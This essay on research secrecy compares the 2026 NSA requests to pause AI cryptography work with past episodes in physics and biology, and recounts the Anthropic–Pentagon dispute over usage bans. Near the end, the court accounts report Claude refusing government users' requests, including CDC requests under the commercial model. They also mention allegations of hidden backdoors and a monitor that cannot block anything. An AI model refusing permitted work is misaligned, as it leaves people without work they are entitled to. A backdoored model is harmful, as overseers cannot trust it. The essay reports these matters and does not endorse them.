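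On December 2 the NSA told the owners, operators and suppliers of national security systems to speed up their move to post-quantum encryption. *NSA Urges Immediate Move to Post-Quantum Encryption After AI Cryptography Warnings* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the agency cited recent discoveries by AI companies that affect systems in use, but named neither the companies nor the systems. *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) quotes the NSA and two other federal offices as seeing no "immediate and widespread threat". Britain's National Cyber Security Centre also called for faster migration, but advised most users to take a measured approach.

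Otto understandably connected the warning with Anthropic's lattice papers, which had come out that week. The companies clarified on December 5 that the government had meant the unpublished weaknesses, which do not involve lattices. For three days, a careful reader might have concluded that the NSA was worried about the standards it was telling people to adopt. A warning with so little detail can mislead defenders, at least when another discovery is in the news.

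### Reported pauses and proposed rules

The claim that the NSA asked companies to pause their research rests on unnamed sources. On December 3 the New York Times reported that the agency had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause work on cryptography and limit any further research to a small team that coordinates with the agency. Faisal (2026) noted in *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* that nobody involved had publicly confirmed or denied the request. The Information's *OpenAI Tells Researchers to Steer Clear of Cryptography-Breaking Math* reports that Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, told staff to stop using the company's AI on problems whose solutions might break encryption.

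Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), a Reuters report from December 7, also names Google. Two people familiar with the matter said all three companies had paused at the NSA's request, and that Google's research had nearly stopped in November. One of the two people said Anthropic had been waiting since October.

VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, is less sure that every company complied. He writes, without naming his sources, that the government and the companies had been talking since the summer. By his account, the companies had not broken encryption but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power, and some intelligence officials feared that China would steal the work. He also says that the government has rejected or pulled back several unreleased models. That would be a much larger intervention, and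 the claim needs better evidence than one article without named sources.

According to Reuters' two sources, the NSA is now considering rules that would:

- require people in the AI industry to hold a US security clearance for sensitive cryptography work;
- give the agency a first look at any significant code-breaking result;
- limit the ability of commercial AI users to find weaknesses in encryption.

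The agency has reportedly shown these proposals to the companies. Reuters could not establish whether the proposals would be legal requirements, who would enforce them or how widely they would apply.

The public statements are consistent with these reports but do not confirm them. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said on a podcast that the government was right to decide "who sees what when" in this field. The joint statement describes restricted access to the findings, tighter security and new safeguards on commercial and internal models, but does not mention a pause. It also defends testing a model's ability to break codes, because early discovery gives defenders time to act. If the companies did stop at the NSA's request, that passage looks like a polite objection to the request.

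### Who knew, who could refuse and who was warned

| | 1975–1982 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| What the disputed results offered | New ways to protect messages | Weaknesses in systems people already use |
| Who held the knowledge | University researchers and anyone who read their papers | Anthropic, OpenAI and the US government |
| Who could refuse the NSA | Authors, universities, journals and NSF | Company management, unless the rules become compulsory |
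| Who learned of the results | The public, usually through ordinary publication | The government first, then the public without details |

Whether publishing was wise depends most on the kind of result. Diffie, Hellman and the MIT group gave the public stronger encryption, and the NSA stood to lose some of its ability to intercept communications. Publishing the weaknesses of 2026 would help people break cryptography already in use. The good outcome of publishing RSA is therefore poor evidence that Anthropic and OpenAI should publish their methods now.

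In the first dispute, researchers could also turn to institutions that had their own purposes and did not depend on the NSA's approval. When the NSA disliked Adleman's proposal, NSF still funded it. When Meyer threatened Hellman, Stanford's lawyer advised him and the IEEE went ahead with its conference. The exception was Davida, who had applied for a patent and had to obey the government until it backed down.

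At an AI company, the same management employs the researcher, pays for the project, owns the model and decides what to publish. Once management agrees to a request from the NSA, an employee who disagrees can't turn to another funder without leaving. The 1985 directive on fundamental research covers federally funded work, so it doesn't obviously help a company that funds its own research. Company money made the researchers independent of military grants, but it also meant that the NSA had to persuade only a few executives.

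The 2026 warning was better than this concentration of power might suggest. Yu Yu, a cryptographer at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, had told *Nature* that a company with a practical attack should disclose the attack's existence, withhold the details and give everyone time to switch systems. The NSA and the companies roughly did this, even though they said they had no practical attack. People who know which replacement is sound can switch to it without knowing which system is weak. According to VandeHei, the NSA issued its warning sooner than the companies had expected.

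Still, outsiders can't tell how long the public had to wait, because the companies won't release the dates. Keeping a method secret protects people who use the weak system. Knowing the month of discovery probably wouldn't help an attacker much, although a rival laboratory might learn from it how far ahead the two companies are.

### How much time secrecy can buy

Restraint in publishing is most useful when people can repair a weakness but need time to do it, and encryption is slow to replace. In 1982 the government still used some coding equipment from shortly after the Second World War, and the NSA was designing codes that it expected to last until 2030. An executive order in 2026 moved the deadline for federal agencies to finish switching to post-quantum cryptography from 2035 to 2030. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to switch their own systems in the first half of 2027, and the critical ones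 sooner. Hospitals and water companies with old equipment and little money will probably take much longer.

If the companies published their methods today, attackers could therefore have years to use them, instead of the few weeks that a software patch often takes. However, secrecy cannot protect every message. The NSA warned that adversaries are already collecting encrypted messages to read later, and a new standard cannot protect messages that have already been copied.

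The main objection is that other people can discover the same mathematics. Christopher Soghoian, an independent security expert, told Reuters that "there is no way to maintain a monopoly over math" and that foreign AI companies would simply do the research that Americans could not. The history of public-key encryption partly supports his argument. Mathematicians at GCHQ, the NSA's British counterpart, secretly worked out its main ideas before the Stanford and MIT researchers found them independently. Anthropic and OpenAI also reached their recent findings separately.

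One of Reuters' sources said that the pause had already set Anthropic back nearly two months and that, by some estimates, Chinese models were only 90 days behind American ones. If those estimates are right, secrecy might delay rivals by a few months, long enough to protect some critical systems but far too short to protect a whole economy. The delay could be longer if rivals do not look at the same problem or lack the computing power. Theft could shorten it, which is the best reason for limiting who has access.

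These arguments support withholding the methods more strongly than they support stopping the research. The joint statement cites Shafi Goldwasser, a Turing Award-winning cryptographer, who argues that slowing legitimate research will not prevent adversaries from making similar discoveries. A pause also deprives defenders of evidence that some systems resist attack. In its lattice work, Anthropic found no better attack on post-quantum systems that use unstructured lattices, and the Cryptography Incident Review Group treated this as meaningful evidence that they are secure. The group asked AI companies to report which systems resisted attack and how hard the companies had tried to break them, because people who are about to replace their encryption need this information.

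Clearances would create problems too. American AI companies employ many foreign experts, and one of Reuters' sources said that some non-American cryptographers might lose access to their own work. Clearances would also prevent people who know about a weakness from discussing it with most of the academics who could suggest a repair.

The proposed first look would meet the NSA's old complaint about blockbuster papers, since the agency would no longer have to rush to act before a journal published them. But the NSA, which reads foreign messages, would also learn of a weakness before the people who depend on the code. It might be tempted to delay a warning so that it could keep reading those messages, and the history of the Data Encryption Standard gives grounds for this worry. The agency's quick warning in December is evidence against it, but a single case under heavy press attention isn't enough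 to settle the question.

Companies could let outsiders check a finding without publishing it. In March 2026 Google Research estimated what a quantum computer would need to attack the encryption behind cryptocurrencies. *Safeguarding cryptocurrency by disclosing quantum vulnerabilities responsibly* (sysdesign-wiki, 2026) describes how Google withheld the details and published a zero-knowledge proof, which lets others verify a claim without learning the secret behind it. This method may not work for every kind of weakness. Where it doesn't, an appeal committee like the one from 1981 could review the NSA's objections, preferably with some members the government didn't choose and a deadline like the 60 days in Adleman's grant.

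## Earlier cases from nuclear physics, medicine and biology

Physicists tried voluntary secrecy almost forty years before the NSA began asking cryptographers for their manuscripts. In the 1970s biologists publicly paused some of their own experiments, and the US government has since attached safety rules to its grants. AI researchers often look back to these episodes. In 2017, for instance, a group drew up principles for AI at Asilomar, the California conference center where biologists had agreed on safeguards in 1975.

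### Fission papers before the bomb project

In December 1938, chemists in Berlin split the uranium nucleus. If each split nucleus released neutrons, these could split more nuclei in a chain reaction and perhaps cause an enormous explosion. *Scientists with a secret*, an article by the historian Spencer Weart in *Physics Today*, describes how a group of physicists tried in spring 1939 to keep research on chain reactions secret. Their leader was Leo Szilard, a Hungarian refugee in New York who, according to Weart, had been concentrating on the problem alone for over five years. He had no job and paid for his experiments at Columbia University with $2,000 borrowed from a friend, so no funder was telling him to keep quiet.

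Leo Szilard assigned a patent on the nuclear chain reaction to the British Admiralty to keep it secret. Patents usually make inventions public, so in 2014 Grace asked Alex Wellerstein, a historian of nuclear secrecy, about this choice (*Interview with Alex Wellerstein*). She was working for MIRI on a study of early efforts to avert predicted problems. MIRI adopted its own policy of secrecy four years later.

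On February 2, 1939, Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot-Curie, whose Paris laboratory was likely to look for the same neutrons. Their letters include an earlier offer to let Szilard carry out an experiment in Paris. In *The Intellectual Migration*, Szilard recalls asking physicists in England, France and America to discuss the matter privately and to publish nothing if uranium did release neutrons. He warned of bombs that would be "extremely dangerous in general and particularly in the hands of certain governments".

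Joliot-Curie did not answer. On March 17 Szilard, Enrico Fermi and Edward Teller met in Washington to decide whether to hold back the Columbia researchers' papers. Fermi wanted to publish but went along with the majority. Within a day or two they learned that the French team had already reported the neutrons in *Nature*.

Szilard's allies tried again by telegram. They proposed that journals record each paper's arrival date, to protect the authors' claim to the discovery, but delay publication. British physicists were willing to cooperate, but Joliot-Curie cabled in April that he had studied the question and thought it best to publish.

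His refusal was understandable. *Nuclear Fission* (1986), a history of reactions to the discovery, describes the possibility of a terrible bomb as common knowledge in 1939, and a laboratory that delayed publication could lose credit to a competitor. But a measurement can be more useful than a general idea. On April 22 the French team published an estimate of how many neutrons each fission releases, which suggested that a chain reaction would work. Two days later Paul Harteck and Wilhelm Groth, chemists in Hamburg, wrote to the German army about a possible new explosive.

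In an interview presented by the Atomic Heritage Foundation, Lew Kowarski of the French team in Paris recalled "a kind of collaboration by publication" with Fermi, which ended around September 1939. Because of the war, the team deposited its next results with the Academy of Sciences in a sealed envelope.

In the United States, Szilard persuaded Columbia in 1940 to withhold a measurement showing that graphite could help sustain a chain reaction. German physicists made their own measurement, got a discouraging result and gave up on graphite. Historians disagree about how much the secrecy mattered, because German officials also worried about the cost of pure graphite.

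The agreement still had gaps. In June 1940 the *Physical Review* published the discovery of neptunium, a step toward plutonium, and British physicists protested. Gregory Breit, a physicist at the University of Wisconsin, had by then proposed a review committee under the National Research Council. Editors sent the committee any fission paper they had doubts about. Breit usually circulated the paper to a few physicists, and the editors followed their advice. Authors kept their claim to priority, and when the *Physical Review* published the discovery of plutonium in 1946, it printed the date it had received the paper.

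The government had little influence over the physicists' agreement. It gave Columbia its first $6,000 for fission research in early 1940, a year after Szilard's letter, and the journals joined the agreement voluntarily. The Army took over in 1942, and classification replaced the agreement.

These physicists were better at noticing a risk early than almost anyone since. They also kept their withholding fairly narrow, because the committee looked only at doubtful papers and planned to publish them eventually. Independent checking was weaker, since several reviewers were working on uranium themselves. Warning the people at risk posed a different problem, because nobody could defend a city against such a bomb. Szilard and Albert Einstein warned President Roosevelt in 1939, and their warning helped start an American bomb project.

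Nobody seems to have tested whether stopping publication would itself reveal information. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that Western scientists had stopped publishing on fission, and he wrote to Stalin that they must be working on a bomb. A rival could draw a similar conclusion if AI companies suddenly stopped publishing on cryptography.

### Radiation experiments and the fear of lawsuits

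Manhattan Project doctors needed to know how much plutonium a worker's body could safely hold. From 1945 to 1947, they and their colleagues injected it into 18 hospital patients, most of them at the universities of Rochester, Chicago and California. The patients could expect no medical benefit. With one possible exception, there is no good evidence that the patients knew what they were being given.

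President Clinton set up an advisory committee in 1994 to investigate government-sponsored radiation experiments on people. According to the National Library of Medicine, the committee covered the years 1944 to 1974 and also examined deliberate releases of radiation into the environment. The Department of Energy (DOE), which inherited the weapons program, keeps the committee's 1995 report online.

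The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), a civilian agency, took over from the Army in January 1947. According to the DOE chapter *The AEC's Reaction*, the agency's leaders reacted strongly when they learned of the injections. They wrote requirements for future research on human subjects but kept the injections secret, evidently out of concern for public relations and legal liability rather than national security. In an April 1947 memo, the AEC ordered staff to classify documents on human experiments that "might have adverse effect on public opinion or result in legal suits".

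The agency therefore recognized a wrong and hid it at about the same time. Secrecy also weakened the new protections. In 1953 Charles Wilson, the Secretary of Defense, issued a memorandum on experiments with human subjects, but according to DOE, both the memorandum and the discussions behind it were secret, so patients could hardly insist that its rules be followed.

The AEC's decision protected officials from the consequences of what their program had done, so its motive was neither safety nor advantage. The committee accepted that a government may need to keep secrets in an intense crisis, but not to avoid embarrassment or possible lawsuits. Presidents have since forbidden classification meant to prevent embarrassment, but that rule is hard to enforce when the official who would be embarrassed also decides what outsiders may see.

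By the five tests, this is the worst of the earlier cases. The patients most needed a warning, but the AEC did not tell the survivors about the plutonium until the 1970s. No independent body could examine the whole program for about fifty years. The government also waited until 1994 to disclose the full details of 250 deliberate releases of radiation near Pueblo lands in New Mexico (Los Angeles Times, 1995).

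The committee recommended compensation for people whom the experiments had physically harmed. According to AIP, it also recommended compensation wherever the government had deliberately hidden a person's participation to avoid liability or embarrassment. Clinton ordered agencies to review their rules for research on human subjects. In its formal response, the White House conceded that misuse of secrecy adds to mistrust of government.

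This is the strongest evidence that a defense mission can hide harm, because the committee could read officials' reasons in their internal papers. Outsiders rarely have such direct evidence of an AI company's motives. But it doesn't show how often such concealment happened, and many of the thousands of experiments from those years used small doses that probably hurt nobody. A civilian agency made the decision in 1947, and universities carried out most of the injections, so neither civilian control nor a university setting gave much protection. Open publication doesn't guarantee decent treatment either, since the government doctors who left men with syphilis untreated reported on them in medical journals for decades.

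### Recombinant DNA and the rules attached to grants

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms and copy it inside bacteria, a technique called recombinant DNA. Some of them feared that an altered bacterium might escape from a laboratory and spread disease. In July 1974 Paul Berg of Stanford and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to put off the experiments that worried them most. Nobody could enforce the pause, but there is no well-known case of a biologist breaking it.

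The moratorium on some recombinant DNA experiments lasted until February 1975, when about 140 people, mostly biologists but also lawyers and journalists, met at Asilomar. They agreed to resume most of the work with precautions that matched the estimated risk. Riskier experiments would require better-sealed laboratories and weakened bacteria that could barely survive outside them, and scientists would not do the most dangerous ones. The organizers kept biological weapons and the ethics of altering human genes off the agenda, which made agreement easier. The lawyers' warning that scientists could be liable for an accident probably helped too.

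In June 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, turned these ideas into detailed guidelines. Anyone who took NIH money for such work had to follow them or risk losing the money. The rules have changed many times, but NIH (2026) still describes them as a term and condition of its awards. Institutions must also register a biosafety committee with NIH and report serious accidents.

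This case does well on most of the tests. The scientists raised the alarm publicly before anyone was hurt. Two NIH researchers, Wallace Rowe and Malcolm Martin, led what was essentially a red-team exercise, deliberately setting up a bad case in a high-security laboratory to find out how dangerous it would be. The danger was much smaller than people had feared, and NIH began relaxing its rules in 1978. The weak point was that regulation was not independent, because the agency that promoted and paid for the research also regulated it.

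Companies that took no NIH money did not have to follow the guidelines. The drug makers' trade association promised that its members would generally comply, but the members objected to revealing their plans. They also objected to a ten-liter limit on batches of bacteria, which was far too small for making a drug. In 1980 NIH opened a voluntary program that let companies submit projects for review while protecting their trade secrets.

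In the race to produce human insulin, the rules restricted a university group more than its commercial rival. In 1978 Walter Gilbert's team from Harvard had to take an experiment with human DNA to a high-security government laboratory in England. Genentech, a young California company, used genes built from chemicals, which the guidelines treated much more leniently, and it wasn't bound by the guidelines anyway. Genentech's team succeeded first and, as far as anyone knows, did nothing reckless.

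Congress considered bills in 1977 to extend the federal guidelines to companies but passed none of them. Cambridge, Massachusetts, home to Harvard and MIT, passed an ordinance that year covering every laboratory in the city, whoever funded the work. Companies seem to have mostly followed the federal guidelines anyway, perhaps because they feared a stricter law. Their clean record is only modest evidence that voluntary compliance works, because the hazard was so small.

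### The H5N1 papers

NIH failed to catch a more serious risk before it paid for the research. It funded Ron Fouchier of Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka of the University of Wisconsin–Madison to study whether H5N1 bird flu could become able to spread among people. By 2011 both had made viruses that spread between mammals in the laboratory. Grant reviewers had judged the projects' scientific merit, but the serious review of their danger came when the teams tried to publish.

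The government asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, a panel of outside experts, to read the papers. In December 2011 the government announced the panel's unanimous recommendation that the journals publish the general conclusions without the details that would let others repeat the work. The panel could only advise, and under the 1985 directive on fundamental research, the government would normally have had to classify the results to control them. *Science* and *Nature* also already had the manuscripts.

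In January 2012, 39 flu researchers announced a voluntary 60-day pause in this kind of research, which they extended to about a year. The panel met again in March to consider revised papers and voted unanimously to support publishing Kawaoka's in full and 12 to 6 to support publishing the data, methods and conclusions in Fouchier's. Its members had new information about the risks and the possible benefits for tracking flu in nature. They had also learned that the government had no practical way to give the full papers only to people who needed them. Michael Osterholm, a dissenting member, complained that the organizers had tilted the meeting toward publication. Both papers appeared in full by June.

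The lack of a way to share details with only vaccine makers and health agencies was probably as important as the new evidence. The panel had to either keep the details from defenders or give them to everyone, so it could not easily pass the tests of warning defenders and withholding only what was necessary. AI companies can at least give selected users access to a model without handing over its weights.

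The Dutch government, unlike the American panel, could require an export license. It required Fouchier to get one before sending his paper to *Science*, and he applied under protest. Such a requirement applies to researchers regardless of who funds them, though it can also delay a warning to health officials abroad.

Supporters of the research saw it as a way to learn how a virus might evolve in nature before it did. The case for red-teaming is similar and has the same drawback, which is that testers create the thing they are worried about. The danger is greater with a virus because nobody can patch it after it escapes.

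In October 2014, after several accidents at federal laboratories that year, the White House stopped new federal funding for certain gain-of-function research on flu and the viruses that cause SARS and MERS. Such research gives an organism new or stronger abilities. The White House asked everyone else working on these projects to pause voluntarily. The funding pause ended in December 2017, when the health department began reviewing the riskiest proposals before NIH could fund them. This moved the review to the right point, six years after the H5N1 dispute.

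### The policy in force in 2026

In May 2025 President Trump ordered a stricter policy on high-risk life sciences research and gave the White House about four months to write it. The White House missed the deadline, and Bryce Nickels, a geneticist who had advised NIH, told *Reason* (2025) that there was no practical reason for the delay. The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) appeared on July 20, 2026, and replaced the policies of 2012, 2014, 2017 and 2024.

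It bans federal money for "dangerous gain-of-function" research. The definition covers seven outcomes, such as making an agent more harmful or harder to treat, but only if the work could also have significant negative consequences for society. Earlier rules relied more on lists of particular organisms. A project that might meet the definition, but hasn't been shown to, goes through these steps:

1. The lead researcher assesses the project and signs a statement about the result.
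2. If it might qualify, the researcher and a committee of at least five experts at the institution compare its risks and benefits.
3. If an agency wants to fund it, they write a full assessment and a plan to keep the work from becoming dangerous.
4. A single federal review body advises the agency, if possible within 90 days.

The review body may audit up to 25% of the statements in which researchers denied any such risk. A researcher whose project unexpectedly becomes dangerous must stop at once and notify the funder within 24 hours. Violators can lose their grants and become ineligible for federal life sciences money for up to five years.

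These rules apply to every federal agency that funds life sciences research, so a military agency and NIH face the same ban, but an agency may ask for a faster review if it considers a project critical to national security. The funding agencies set up the review body and make the final funding decisions, so the US Government overstates the body's independence when it calls it an "independent third party".

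Critics worry more about the definition. Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese account of the dispute, reports that Marc Lipsitch, a Stanford epidemiologist who has long wanted stricter oversight, thought the policy might prove too loose or too strict in practice. Agencies had paused 40 projects since 2025, and about half concerned tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable. CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* quotes Allen Segal of ASM, the microbiologists' society, who would rather invest in safer facilities and training. Osterholm directs CIDRAP, a research center, but its article covers the critics' views at length.

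NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) kept the paused projects on hold until the agency set its own detailed rules. The government's policy gives the deadline for such guidance as both 120 and 180 days, so it is due in either mid-November 2026 or mid-January 2027. In mid-November, Harvard Medical School was still telling researchers to wait for the guidance in *Immediate*, its running list of rule changes.

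This policy is much better at identifying risks early than the system that funded the H5N1 work. It is less successful at withholding only what is necessary, at least while harmless projects are on hold. Its publication rules are surprisingly mild. Authors must describe their precautions if a journal asks, and editors "could consider" stricter review. Institutions must avoid releasing information that would compromise safety or national security, but the same sentence protects confidential business information, so outsiders may again struggle to tell whether an institution withheld something for safety or to keep an advantage.

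### How far a grant condition reaches

Conditions on grants work because most university scientists will need another grant. In 1980 Martin Cline of the University of California, Los Angeles, treated patients in Italy and Israel with recombinant DNA without his university's permission. NIH had no authority over hospitals in either country, but it withdrew some of his funding. A funder can also act before the research begins, as Stanford's ethics panel does, and can change its rules without waiting for Congress.

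NIH has gradually extended its reach by putting conditions on whole institutions. NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) proposes replacing the recombinant DNA guidelines with a policy on all biological hazards to human health. An institution that took any NIH money would have to apply the new policy even to projects funded by others. NIH took comments until October 19 and had not adopted the policy by mid-November.

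| Rule | Whom it binds | Whom or what it misses |
|---|---|---|
| NIH guidelines, 1976 | Projects with NIH money, and later other recombinant DNA work at the same institutions | Companies without NIH money |
| Funding pause, 2014–2017 | Certain federally funded work on three kinds of virus | Everyone else, who could pause voluntarily |
| US policy, July 2026 | Federally funded life sciences research | Private laboratories without federal money, and most purely computational work |
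| NIH draft, August 2026 | All laboratory research on biological hazards at institutions with NIH money | Institutions without NIH money |

Under the July policy, an institution with federal life sciences funding must report dangerous research that others pay for, but the ban doesn't apply to that research. The US Government can only encourage laboratories without federal money to take equivalent precautions, and it acknowledges that stopping all such work by American organizations would take a new law.

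The gap for computational work is especially relevant to AI. A team with a federal grant may still use software to design a dangerous organism, unless the project involves a country or organization on the government's restricted lists. The ban applies once the team proposes to make the organism. That distinction made sense when the laboratory work was the difficult part, but it becomes less safe as AI does more of the design and someone else can make the organism with private money. The White House has promised only that agencies will monitor the combination of AI and biology.

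Grant conditions wouldn't apply to most frontier AI research, because the companies that build the most capable models don't need NSF's money. Strict conditions could even push risky projects toward those companies, as the insulin race suggests. They could still require university researchers to assess how their code might be misused before releasing it.

A funder can also influence companies it doesn't fund by controlling what its researchers buy. According to Harvard Medical School, guidance that NIH issued on November 13, 2026 requires recipients of federal money, starting in July 2027, to buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that follow a national screening policy. A supplier that screens orders to keep its university customers may well screen orders from all its customers. Similarly, NSF could let its researchers spend grant money only on AI models whose developers allow outside evaluation.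 This rule would put little pressure on developers if universities were minor customers, so it would work much better coming from a larger buyer.

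## When the military becomes a company's customer

DARPA's restricted contracts limit what researchers may publish. When the Pentagon buys a finished AI model, the company may instead try to restrict the Pentagon by forbidding certain uses in the contract. The Pentagon is a much larger buyer than any university, and in 2026 it used that position to press AI companies to drop some of their safety rules.

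### Google and Project Maven

The Pentagon started Project Maven in April 2017 because its drones were recording more video than analysts could watch. It wanted software that could pick out vehicles, buildings and people in the footage. Google joined as a subcontractor that September, but its role wasn't public until Gizmodo reported it in March 2018. Google said its software flagged images for people to review and was for non-offensive uses only.

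Many employees rejected that distinction because the analysts who reviewed the images could help choose targets. By early April, more than 3,000 employees had signed a letter asking Sundar Pichai to cancel the contract and promise that Google would never build technology for warfare. About a dozen resigned. On June 1, Diane Greene, the head of Google's cloud business, told staff that the company would not renew the contract when it expired in March 2019.

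The protest probably worked because the employees were hard to replace and the contract was small. Gizmodo put its value at $9 million or more, while Google's parent company had taken in about $110 billion the year before. Internal emails suggested that executives had hoped it would eventually bring in as much as $250 million a year, so Google may have given up more than the contract's reported value.

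A week after Greene's announcement, Pichai published a set of AI principles that listed four kinds of work Google would not pursue, including weapons and any surveillance that violated international norms. Google would still help the military with cybersecurity, training and veterans' health care. That October it withdrew from bidding for a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $10 billion, partly because it could not be sure the work would fit the principles. It also lacked some required certifications, so it might not have won anyway.

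The military lost little, because Palantir and other companies kept working on Maven. In February 2025 Google deleted the whole list of work it would not pursue. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, and James Manyika, a senior vice president, explained that countries were competing for leadership in AI and that democracies should lead. The new principles promise human oversight and respect for international law and human rights. Outsiders would find it much harder to tell whether Google had broken these promises than whether it had built a weapon.

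Google had made the pledge on its own, so it could withdraw it without anyone else's consent. Its staff also had less influence by then. In 2024 the company had fired about 50 employees after protests against a cloud contract with the Israeli government.

### The contracts of 2025

OpenAI had also loosened its rules in January 2024, removing a general ban on military uses from its policy but keeping a ban on developing weapons. In June 2025 it won a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million. Anthropic, Google and Elon Musk's xAI each received one with the same ceiling in July. The Pentagon did not have to spend the full amount on any of them. It wanted to try out the most advanced models in office work and military operations.

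Anthropic's contract ran for two years, but American defense and intelligence agencies had been using Claude since 2024. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California describes that history in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). From March 2025, the Pentagon used Claude Gov, a version for national security work, through other companies' platforms. Anthropic received a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting.

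Anthropic had already relaxed its rules considerably for the Pentagon. By January 2026 those rules allowed offensive cyber operations, analysis of foreign intelligence and some intelligence collection. They still banned mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon attacks without a person controlling it.

These bans were only promises in a contract. Anthropic could not see how the military used Claude and had no technical way to enforce the bans. Claude Gov included a monitor that gave each request a risk score, but Anthropic could not read the scores and the monitor could not block anything.

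### The argument over two limits

In fall 2025 the Pentagon wanted to put Claude on GenAI.mil, its own AI platform. It asked Anthropic to remove every restriction and accept "all lawful uses" by the department and its contractors. On January 9, 2026, Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, ordered officials to include similar wording in every contract for AI services.

Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept the two bans. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, negotiated by email with Emil Michael, the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering, and gave a different reason for each ban. Anthropic had concluded from its testing that Claude was not reliable enough to run lethal weapons, where a mistake could be grave. On surveillance, Amodei argued that AI can do things existing law was not written to address. Claude might also collect more information about Americans than its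 user intended. Amodei offered several times to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

As a seller, Anthropic has a stronger argument about reliability than about surveillance, because it knows its own model's faults better than a general does. It has no special knowledge of how much surveillance a democracy should permit, though it could reasonably decline to take part.

Michael's main objection was that the company would gain a role in military operations. In a later declaration, he said Anthropic's leaders had stated in December that the Pentagon would have to call them for permission if it needed an exception to one of the bans. Anthropic presumably meant this as flexibility, but an officer would understandably not want to depend on reaching a supplier by phone.

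Hegseth met Amodei on February 24. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said that other suppliers had never raised them. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept all lawful uses. Otherwise, he would declare the company a risk to the military's supply chain or use the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply what national defense requires. The two threats are hard to reconcile, since the first implies that Claude is dangerous and the second that it is essential.

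Amodei replied publicly on February 26. He accepted that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions, but said Anthropic could not "in good conscience" provide the access the Pentagon wanted.

### What the government did

The next afternoon, President Trump announced on social media that every federal agency must stop using Anthropic's technology, giving those that depended on it up to six months. About an hour later, Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power" over military operations and directed his department to label it a supply chain risk. He also forbade military contractors, suppliers and partners from doing any business with Anthropic, even business unrelated to defense.

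Formal paperwork followed, including a four-page memo dated March 2 in which Michael warned that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during a military operation, and that Claude might contain hidden biases or backdoors. He also cited the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" and a report that one of its executives had questioned Claude's use in an operation. Yet on March 4, the day Anthropic received notice of the label, Michael sent Amodei a revised contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

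The label was meant for suppliers that might be working for an enemy. Congress passed one of the laws behind it in 2010, when lawmakers feared sabotage through foreign-made equipment. As of September 2026, Anthropic was still the only American company to have received the label, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War*.

### Two courts reach opposite conclusions

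Hegseth had acted under two laws, so Anthropic had to sue in two courts. In California, Lin suspended the government's measures in March, and on August 27 she ruled for Anthropic on almost every claim. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for its public criticism, and had given it no chance to respond beforehand. She also found that Anthropic did not meet the 2010 law's definition of a supply chain risk, which requires a danger that an adversary will sabotage or subvert a system.

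The technical evidence favored Anthropic, which cannot change a model or shut it down after delivering it. The government stopped relying on the claim that Anthropic might interfere during an operation and argued instead that the company might secretly corrupt a future version. The Pentagon and its cloud suppliers test each new version before approving it, however, and the government had not explained why those tests would be inadequate.

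The Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit heard the case under the second law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. In April it refused to suspend the label while it considered the case. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* quotes the judges as weighing a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interfering with military purchasing during a war. On September 25 the court ruled two to one for the Pentagon.

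Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that the Pentagon had "ample support" for finding a security risk. *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports two of his reasons: restrictions built into Claude had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked, and there had been a dispute over whether the contract allowed Claude's use in an overseas operation. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented over whether Anthropic fit the law's definition of a risk.

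The judges differed about the facts as well as the law. Lin found that when Claude refused requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the agency had been using the ordinary commercial model, and that Anthropic had worked to fix the problem. She also found that Amodei had told the Pentagon he had no objection to the overseas use. The majority thought the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic refused an essential contract term, while Lin thought it had acted because Anthropic refused in public.

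Lin's account of the motive is more convincing, because Michael's own memo lists the company's dealings with the press among the reasons for the label. The majority had a better point about unpredictability. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that Judge Neomi Rao called the model "a fundamental black box" at the hearing in May. A buyer of such a product has to trust the seller to some extent. But the government had conceded in Lin's court that Claude was no riskier in this respect than any other AI model, so this reason would apply equally to the companies replacing Anthropic.

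### How matters stood in late 2026

Both rulings remained in effect in the fall. Lin's decision allowed federal agencies other than the Pentagon to use Claude and allowed military contractors to do unrelated business with Anthropic. The D.C. Circuit's decision kept Claude out of the Pentagon's own systems, including those that contractors run for it. The government's appeal of Lin's earlier injunction was still pending in October.

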